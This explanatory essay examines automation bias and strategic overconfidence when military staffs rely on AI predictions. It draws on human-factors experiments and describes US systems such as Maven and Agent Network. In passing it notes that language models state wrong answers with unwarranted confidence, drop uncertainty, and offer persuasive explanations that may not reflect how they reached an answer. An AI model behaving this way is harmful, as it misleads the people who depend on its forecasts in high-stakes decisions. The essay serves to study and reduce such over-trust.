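# Automation bias and strategic overconfidence when military planners rely on AI predictions

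## What is automation bias, and what do military planners ask AI to predict?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. This matters to militaries because their staffs now use artificial intelligence to predict what an enemy will do, draft plans and rank targets. A commander who treats this output as certain may move troops or start fighting based on a prediction that could be wrong.

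In a hypothetical case, a commander has one force in the north of a country and another in the south, two days' march apart. A planning system forecasts with 95% confidence that the enemy will attack in the north within 72 hours. Meanwhile, a patrol in the south has reported bridging equipment near a river. The commander can leave the southern force where it is, send all of it north, or send half. Sending half is force splitting, which means dividing a force so that its parts cannot quickly support one another. The commander can also launch a pre-emptive attack, which means attacking first in the belief that the enemy is about to attack.

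### Errors of trust

An error of commission means acting on wrong advice from a system. The commander makes one if the southern force marches, the patrol's report goes into a file, and the enemy then crosses the river. An error of omission means failing to act because the system raised no alert. Duty officers make one if they are so used to the system's warnings that they take a blank screen as evidence that nothing is happening in the south.

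People show the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. For example, a commander might ignore a forecast out of dislike for software, even though the software has a better record than the staff.

Diagnosing these faults requires knowing how accurate the system is and how far reliance on it exceeded that accuracy. The outcome alone is not enough, because a forecast that deserves 95% confidence still fails one time in twenty, and a commander who followed it and lost may simply have had bad luck.

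Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its forecasts come true. If a system is well calibrated, the predicted event follows in about 95 of every 100 cases where it displays 95%. If the event follows in only 70, the displayed confidence is 25 points too high. But good calibration does not make a system useful. If the enemy attacks on a front in one week out of ten, the base rate is 10%. The base rate is how often an event happens, before considering any particular warning. A system that displays 10% every week is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the commander judge whether an attack is more likely this week than in any other.

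### Over-trust in a tool and overconfidence in a plan

Strategic overconfidence is putting your own side's chance of success in a campaign or war higher than the evidence supports. Leaders suffered from it long before computers. It can occur without automation bias, which is too much trust in an automated system's advice, and automation bias can occur without it. A commander may over-trust a system that predicts defeat and call off an attack that would have worked. Another may ignore the system's predictions entirely and still be too sure of victory.

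Trusting a forecast too much makes a commander overconfident in a plan that depends on it. Suppose the commander sends the whole southern force north, giving the campaign an 80% chance of success if the enemy attacks in the north and a 10% chance if the attack comes in the south. A commander who accepts the 95% forecast will put the overall chance of success at 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 76.5%. If forecasts labeled 95% come true only 70% of the time, the correct figure is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 59%. The commander overestimates the chance of success by 17.5 percentage points, even without misjudging the strength of either force.

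The excess equals the forecast's overstatement (0.25) multiplied by the gap between the plan's two chances of success (0.70). A bad forecast is therefore a danger mainly to plans built around one prediction, and plans that work nearly as well wherever the enemy comes are fairly safe from it.

### From intelligence to a decision

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, terrain, supply and unit reports that a decision needs. Each section of the staff keeps a running estimate, which is its current judgement of its part of the situation. The intelligence section sets out what the enemy could do and what it will most likely do. Planners then write several alternative plans, called courses of action, play them through against the expected enemy moves, compare them and recommend one to the commander.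 The commander chooses a plan and is responsible for the choice. Political leaders decide whether to go to war, with advice from senior officers.

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and produces forecasts, targets or plans for a human to accept or reject. Planners can use one at any stage of planning, and an error introduced early is hard to see later. For example, three courses of action may all rest on the same forecast of where the enemy will attack, so choosing among them does not test the forecast.

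### Four outputs, and which of them anyone can check

Object identification is the easiest AI output to check before acting, because a right answer already exists. To confirm that a vehicle in a satellite picture is a missile launcher, an analyst can study the picture, compare it with a radar image or send a drone. Decoys and old imagery still fool people, and recognising a truck does not show who is driving it.

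A forecast of enemy behaviour may have no right answer yet, because the enemy may not have decided what to do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. It says no system can remove the uncertainty from the question "What will the enemy do?" The commander's response can also make the forecast false, because an attack in the south becomes more attractive once the southern force leaves.

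The staff can still do two partial checks. It can test the premises, such as whether supply trucks are really moving north, and it can examine how the system's earlier forecasts turned out. That record has to be long. At the usual 95% confidence level, twenty correct forecasts in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%, and ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 in a row. Both figures assume that the forecasts are independent and that the enemy keeps behaving as before. Few armies will meet one enemy in 59 comparable situations, and CSET points out that data about combat are already scarce.

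A generated plan falls in between. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which Richards and Arrington describe, raters scored machine-made courses of action on whether they were feasible given limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. A staff can check that before anybody moves, but it can't check in the same way whether the plan will work against an enemy who reacts, because that depends on a forecast of enemy behaviour.

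Estimates of how a campaign will end are the hardest to check. Comparable wars are few, the outcome is known only months or years later, and people may still dispute what counted as success. Humans also have a poor record with these estimates. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his department had underestimated how long wars would last (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

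Each of these outputs also feeds the next, from detection to forecast to plan to estimate of success. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. A staff that treated every output as certain would overlook the roughly 19% chance that at least one was wrong.

### What US forces use in late 2026

The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since a presidential order in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum its Secretary sent to senior commanders on 9 January 2026, commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three of these are relevant to planning. Agent Network covers decision support from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking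 it. Ender's Foundry is for simulation and is the closest of the seven to a tool for estimating how a campaign will end, though its published description does not include that function. GenAI.mil gives some three million personnel access to commercial language models. The Secretary also wants AI used in military planning generally, and exercises that make no meaningful use of it will have their funding reviewed.

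The memorandum's main priority is speed. The Secretary writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Project leaders must report how fast they deploy, and future funding depends mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Mission impact could include whether forecasts come true, but there is no such measure in the unclassified text. Usage is easy to count, but it can rise because people trust a tool too much as well as because the tool is good.

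The Secretary also wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. There is a good case for that, because newer models are usually better. But a track record applies only to the model that produced it, so a staff that has spent a year learning when to trust one version must start again, at least in part, with the next.

The Maven Smart System is older than the strategy. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects in surveillance footage. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) recounts a public demonstration in which Stanley, who once led the project, said it was needed because people who stare at screens for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things. That is a fair argument for automation, and people discussing bias can easily forget it.

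Maven now does much more. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes its current functions. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models mark a possible target with a yellow box. The user can select it, see which weapons are near enough to strike it, compare them by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike without leaving the program. Palantir, which supplies the software, also lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning" among its capabilities. Maven later added language models, which help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson. The same interface therefore gives analysts some answers they can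 verify and others that nobody can verify yet.

Stanley said that before Maven, the same work took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow, but each gave someone a chance to recheck the detection. A tired officer copying coordinates may not have checked carefully, though.

CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence supports the claim about speed better than the claim about judgement. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000. A team that small has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

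The number of Maven users has grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to the official Harper quotes. The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In March the Deputy Secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of September. He wrote that the change would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards".

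Agent Network, which MeriTalk dates to 25 June 2026, goes further towards prediction. It consists of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among its uses. The department stresses that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This addresses concerns about autonomous weapons but not automation bias, which by definition occurs while a human is in charge.

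GenAI.mil is the most general of the tools. The Department of War opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is missing because the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

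Officials' figures for the use of GenAI.mil differ somewhat. One official said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Another said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

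Most of that work is probably routine. The Department of War describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified, document-heavy work, but that work includes planning as well as policy, logistics and administration. Officials also intend to put such models on secret and top-secret networks. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse their operators, and that language models can present wrong information with confidence. Testers can score a target detector because it has one task. But a planner who uses a chatbot for travel forms can also ask it where the enemy will attack, and it may answer in the same fluent prose.

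## Why do people and staffs over-trust an automated prediction?

People over-trust automated advice because checking it takes effort, they overrate what machines can do, and other work competes for their attention. Staffs also over-trust it for reasons of their own, including deadlines and fear of blame. Psychologists learned much of this from flight simulator studies, decades before planners could use language models to predict where an enemy would attack.

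### A wrong prompt beside an accurate gauge

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and error rates.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid sometimes failed, and told them the gauges and map were always right.

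Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), even though a gauge or the map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

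The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. An organisation that judged the aid by its total score would buy it, and that would be the right decision unless the twelve events on which the aid failed mattered far more than the other 88.

The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time on average, when the true figure was 94%, but they acted as if they trusted it more than that. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes similar behaviour among pilots in simulated flights. When the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, though they later wrote on a questionnaire that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. So asking commanders how far they trust a planning system may reveal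 little about what they will do when it gives them a forecast.

### Effort, trust and attention

Skitka's group explained the errors mainly by effort. Following a prompt is easier than scanning the gauges, so people rely on the prompt instead of checking. Other researchers blame misplaced trust, because people may look at the gauges and still believe the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person has seen it and follows the machine anyway. Suppose again that the planning system forecasts an attack in the north. The staff shows weak bias if nobody opens the patrol's report of bridging equipment in the south, and strong bias if officers read the report, have no good answer to it, and still move north as confidently as before.

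There is good evidence that people over-trust automated advice partly because checking it takes effort. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues had medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation, with software that warned of dangerous prescriptions. The software cut errors sharply when its warnings were right. When it was wrong, students made more errors of both kinds than students who had no software. One reason, Jovchevski and colleagues note, is that the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

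A game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, provides evidence of misplaced trust. Each player saw a partner's record, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who thought the partner very likely to refuse, only 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert made no significant difference. These players had already looked at the evidence and reached a view, so saving effort does not explain the result well.

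Specialists can over-trust automated predictions too, although the evidence on them is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the pathologists replaced their own estimate with a conflicting one from the AI, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, about 7% of all cases. But a split of 38 to 29 is close enough to even that chance could explain it, and when deciding, a pathologist could not tell whether switching would make the estimate better or worse.

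Effort and trust may together lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

Skitka's later work suggests when each explanation applies. When all the evidence was in plain view, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to obey a wrong recommendation. When people had to search for the evidence, that belief mattered less and their vigilance mattered more. For a military staff, if the patrol's report is in another system behind another login, the likelier danger is that nobody looks at it, whereas if it appears beside the forecast, officers may read it and discount it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interface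 design also contributes to automation bias, even among users as highly trained as pilots.

The remaining explanation is attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Skitka's simulator included such a task, which students performed with a joystick. Competition for attention can't be the full explanation, though, because the students without an aid had the same task and missed almost nothing. The aid seems to have made students feel safe looking elsewhere.

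*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically one of diagnosis rather than monitoring, in which the answer was hard to verify. Few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the pattern is only suggestive. But forecasting an enemy's move is much more like diagnosis than like watching a gauge, and it is harder to verify than either. Giving planners fewer duties and distractions would therefore probably help them less than it would help a pilot.

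### The accuracy paradox

A good record can make an automated aid's failures harder to catch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator, manage its fuel and monitor an automated system that detected malfunctions. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people spotted nearly all the malfunctions, and the system's reliability made no difference.

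Researchers often draw from such results an accuracy paradox, in which consistently accurate aids lead to more uncaught failures than aids of varying accuracy. The 1993 paper makes a slightly different claim, attributing the complacency to constancy. In its experiment, the constant automation was consistently good for some people and consistently poor for others. An aid that always behaves the same way gives its users no reason to check it again. In practice, accuracy and constancy often go together, because very accurate aids seldom surprise anyone.

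Modest gains in accuracy may not make up for lost vigilance, but large gains do, so the paradox does not mean that armies should prefer worse systems. Suppose one system is wrong in 10% of cases and its wary users catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of its recommendations are uncaught errors. A better system is wrong in 5% of cases, but its more relaxed users catch only half of the errors, so the uncaught share rises to 2.5%. If a third system is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, its users could miss 90% of the errors and the uncaught share would still be just 0.45%.

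With the third system, the people checking its predictions miss nine errors in ten. This matters in war because the errors may not be random or equally serious. A system that has predicted an enemy's routine correctly for months is most likely to fail when the enemy abandons that routine, perhaps to attack, and by then the staff has grown used to not checking.

Planning systems also have two features that Parasuraman and Manzey link to stronger bias. Some recommend a specific action rather than only supporting the user's analysis, and users lack feedback on how much confidence each case deserves. A planner may wait weeks to see whether a forecast came true, while a pilot usually learns within minutes whether an alarm was real.

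### Fluent answers and persuasive reasons

Language models add a new difficulty because they will answer almost any question in confident prose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how this affects people's readiness to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their model almost always got wrong.

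In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The second full study also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, people got 28% of the questions right, and their average confidence rating was about 30. With AI, they got 10% right and their confidence rose to 76.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and were reminded of this before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same terms. The AI's advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. When its answer appeared on the screen automatically and no money was at stake, they declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

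Answering film trivia for a ten-cent stake is very different from planning a war. The researchers also chose questions to make a particular model fail, and stronger models answered most of them correctly, so the results do not show how often AI is wrong. But the results are relevant to intelligence officers, who have a duty to tell a commander when nobody knows. For some questions about an enemy, "we don't know" is the only correct answer, and it is harder to give when a tool always offers a different one.

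An AI's confidence can also affect how confident its users are. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and it stayed high after the AI was removed. Feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. If a system forecasts an attack in the north with 95% confidence and an officer who has read the forecast agrees, the commander may therefore mistake the officer's agreement for an independent second opinion.

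Asking the system for its reasons does not reliably prevent over-trust either. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious language model. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them read the explanations.

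Kim and colleagues stress that a model's explanation gives reasons why its answer might be correct, which may not be how the model reached it. A staff that asks a model why the enemy will attack in the north may get a good argument for the forecast but learn little about how reliable it is. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, even an explanation of why an aid might err increased people's trust in it, although they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did.

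### What checking costs

People who don't check every automated recommendation are not necessarily careless, because a staff that checked everything would get little else done. Suppose a system produces 60 recommendations a day, each takes 10 minutes to check, and one in 200 is wrong. Checking them all takes 10 hours a day. The system makes 0.3 errors a day, so even if the checks catch every error, the staff finds one about every three days, or one for every 33 hours of checking. Officers who stop checking under these conditions may be using their time well.

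A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of the check. With *p* at 1 in 200, *d* at 1 and *c* at 10 minutes, the loss has to exceed 2,000 minutes, which is the same 33 hours. If a check finds only half the errors, the threshold doubles to about 67 hours. A supply truck sent to the wrong depot may fall below that. A strike on the wrong building, or a march away from the real attack, is far above it.

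The staff can therefore choose which recommendations to check based on their consequences. If five of the day's 60 recommendations would commit troops or weapons, checking only those takes 50 minutes. At the same error rate, only about one error will appear among them every 40 days, but each could get people killed.

The staff can also check the recommendations that other evidence contradicts. Suppose a contradictory report turns up for 60% of wrong recommendations and only 5% of right ones. About three recommendations a day would then be contradicted, and about one in 18 of those would be wrong. Checking them would take roughly half an hour a day and catch 60% of all errors, at about three hours of work per error instead of 33. The patrol's report from the south is one such contradictory report. People affected by automation bias skip or discount these reports, and so lose the quickest way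 of finding the machine's mistakes.

This calculation depends on the error rate, which a staff seldom knows for forecasts of enemy behaviour. If the true rate is one in 20, checking every forecast would catch three errors a day, at a little over three hours of work per error. An officer who skips checks because "it's nearly always right" is relying on an error rate that nobody has established. The estimate of ten minutes per check is just as doubtful, because some forecasts cannot be checked at all.

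### Pressures inside a staff

Time pressure, the obvious organisational cause, may make the errors from over-trust larger without making over-trust more common. When Rosbach's pathologists were hurried, they gave way to wrong AI advice no more often, but their estimates were further off when they did. The study had only 28 pathologists, so the finding may not hold for military staffs.

Time pressure also leads staffs to drop checks altogether. When software turns intelligence into options within seconds, as the Department of War says its Agent Network does, a ten-minute human check becomes the slowest step and the obvious one to cut. Because the department emphasizes speed and usage, project leaders have little reason to defend the check.

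People also rely on automated predictions to protect themselves from blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Many did not think such tools were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors face similar pressure to follow NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing. Those who depart from its recommendations risk getting a reputation as overprescribers and, in the worst case, losing their licence.

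A staff officer may face the same lopsided incentives. For example, an officer might receive ten units of blame for wrongly overriding the system but only two for wrongly following it, because "the system recommended it". An officer who wants to minimize blame would then override only when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 10 in 12, or 83%. If blame were equal, the threshold would be 50%. The officer could therefore know exactly how reliable the system is and still follow it when it is probably wrong.

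Making someone formally responsible for a decision may not reduce this over-trust. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI support, people who spent less time verifying the AI's output picked fewer of the right applicants, and being responsible for the decision did not make them verify more. The stakes in a hiring experiment are much lower than those a commander faces, but the result casts some doubt on the Department of War's assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision, at least if that assurance is meant to show that they will examine what they approve.

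Adding people does not necessarily add scrutiny. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 two-person crews and found no significant difference in how many wrong instructions they followed. Across the study, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two crew members had each checked independently and either could have stopped the error, a crew would have followed about 29%. The second crew member was partly busy with multiplication problems, as officers on a real staff are partly busy with other work.

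One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people may loaf in the same way when the other team member is a computer. Groupthink, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement, could add to the over-trust, because an officer who questions the forecast must also disagree with colleagues who have already accepted it. Approval from five people may provide little more assurance than approval from one if they all relied on the same forecast.

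Loss of skill also leads to over-trust, but more slowly. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. One study of doctors cannot show how fast planners would lose skill, but they could plausibly lose it in the same way, and the loss would reinforce itself. An officer who no longer writes enemy estimates by hand takes longer to check one and finds fewer of its faults. This makes checking less worthwhile, so the officer does less of it.

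### How a caveat disappears

Uncertainty can also disappear as a forecast moves up the chain of command, even if no one over-trusts the machine. A forecast that the enemy will attack in the north within 72 hours might rest on three inferences: that supply trucks are moving north, that the movement is preparation for an attack rather than an exercise, and that the attack will come within 72 hours. If each inference is 90% likely, all three are necessary, and they are independent, the forecast has about a 73% chance of being correct (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

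Each section can honestly call its own inference "highly likely". But whoever combines the three overstates the prediction by keeping that phrase, because all three are less likely to be right together than any one is alone. Someone short of space at the next level then writes "enemy attacks north within 72 hours", and the commander reads it as fact. Software that condenses reports could also drop the uncertainty, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that language models notoriously tend not to express it.

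Independence is a strong assumption here, because real inferences often share evidence. But however three 90% inferences are related, the probability that all of them are true is between 70% and 90%, so the commander still can't be certain.

A commander who treats that 73% as a fact expects the earlier plan to send the whole southern force north to have an 80% chance of success, when the true chance is about 61%. This error can happen even if nobody in the chain lied or ignored evidence.

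### Is "bias" the right word?

The word "bias" does not describe some of these causes well. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that even "over-reliance" can misdescribe what happens when people err with computer support, and can lead to remedies that miss the cause. Training, for instance, is a popular remedy, but it does not help an officer who follows the system out of fear for their career.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "automation bias" only when the person could realistically have reached and recognised the contrary evidence. They hold that when operators have no reasonable time to verify, the fault is wrongful use of the system. They also exclude judges and doctors who follow a score mainly to protect themselves. This definition keeps blame off people who had no real choice, but it can also hide over-trust that an organisation has written into its rules.

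Suppose standing orders tell a staff to act on any forecast to which the system gives a probability above 90%, unless a senior officer objects within ten minutes. A lieutenant who doubts a forecast but acts on it is following orders, not showing automation bias. The people who wrote the order may still be biased, even if they never see a forecast. If such forecasts come true only 70% of the time, and they assumed 90% without checking the record, they relied on the system more than its accuracy warranted. If they knew the record and accepted more errors in return for speed, they took a deliberate risk, and critics should address whether the speed justified the errors.

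It can also be reasonable to follow a machine's prediction despite contrary evidence. Suppose the system correctly gives a northern attack a 95% probability without having used the patrol's report, and the only alternative is an attack in the south. Suppose also that bridging equipment is five times as likely to appear in the south if the enemy plans to attack there as it is if the enemy plans to attack in the north. The report then lowers the odds of a northern attack from 19 to 1 to 3.8 to 1, a probability of about 79%. The staff would be right to still expect the attack in the north, but wrong to keep planning as though the probability were 95%.

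If forecasts labelled 95% come true only 70% of the time, the same patrol report lowers the probability of a northern attack to about 32%, making an attack in the south more likely. The staff sees the same forecast and patrol report in both cases, so whether it is biased in still expecting a northern attack depends on the system's track record.

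## Are soldiers more or less prone to over-trust than civilians?

Officer cadets seem less prone than comparable civilians to follow wrong advice from an AI, at least when they can check the advice visually. The evidence on serving soldiers is mixed. No participants in the experiments below were asked to judge a forecast of what an enemy would do.

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

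Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a teammate usually offered its own identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made its advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

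Because people answered before seeing the advice, a changed answer shows that the advice influenced them. But Horowitz and Kahn mainly counted how often people switched after any advice, right or wrong, so a high rate could reflect either automation bias or sensible use of good advice.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Background was measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds in armies, the officers most at risk are those who have had a brief introduction to AI. The estimate for people with the most background rests on few people, though,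 since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

A background in AI also seems to have helped people choose when to switch. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of correct choices about the algorithm's advice rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

Difficulty and stated confidence had smaller effects. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. They were about 1.7 points more likely to switch when the AI was described as well tested, an effect found mostly among people who already trusted AI. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

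### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main test used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough of the aircraft for people to check the advice themselves.

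| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a right answer on AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, adjusted for personal differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row has higher figures than the second because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The second row's 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so nobody could make an error of commission by following it. Excluding them roughly doubles the rates, to 20 in about 258 for cadets (7.8%) and 143 in about 796 for civilians (18.0%). The last row's figures differ slightly from these because they come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background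 in and attitudes to AI.

The adjusted figures are more useful to a commander, who needs to know how likely an officer is to follow the machine when it is wrong. They are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

The 45% figures may overstate algorithm aversion, because they seem to include people whose first answer was already right. That would weaken Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets received right advice in about 258 of these rounds and did not switch in 229, or 89%. They had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, so in many of the 229 rounds they probably agreed with the AI from the start.

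A rough correction is to assume that first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice. About 59 of the cadets' first answers in the 258 cases would then have been wrong. The cadets switched in 29 of those cases, so they would have rejected right advice about half the time when they needed it. Civilians, who got 52% right in practice, would have rejected it about 80% of the time. Both estimates are loose because the test rounds were harder than practice, but the cadets may have been better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

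### What could explain the cadets' advantage?

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were warier of it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Yet neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice after controlling for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian.

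The cadets were also much better at the task. There were two possible answers, so the civilians' practice score of 52% was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the model, practice scores did not predict errors either, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the public gained much of its experience with chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but deciding whether to believe an AI might require it. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, where 236 of the 529 invited took part in return for a little course credit.

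Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while civilians switched at about the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's quality, which would be a good habit in a well-run army. In the experiment, however, the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding only to a claim about accuracy. Officers with this habit would benefit from an accurate confidence figure, but a system that displays 95% and is right 70% of the time could mislead them more than it misleads people who ignore the display.

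### When the evidence is no longer in view

Civilians deferred to AI advice far more often in a task that gave them no way to check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial pictures, one at a time, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture had a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

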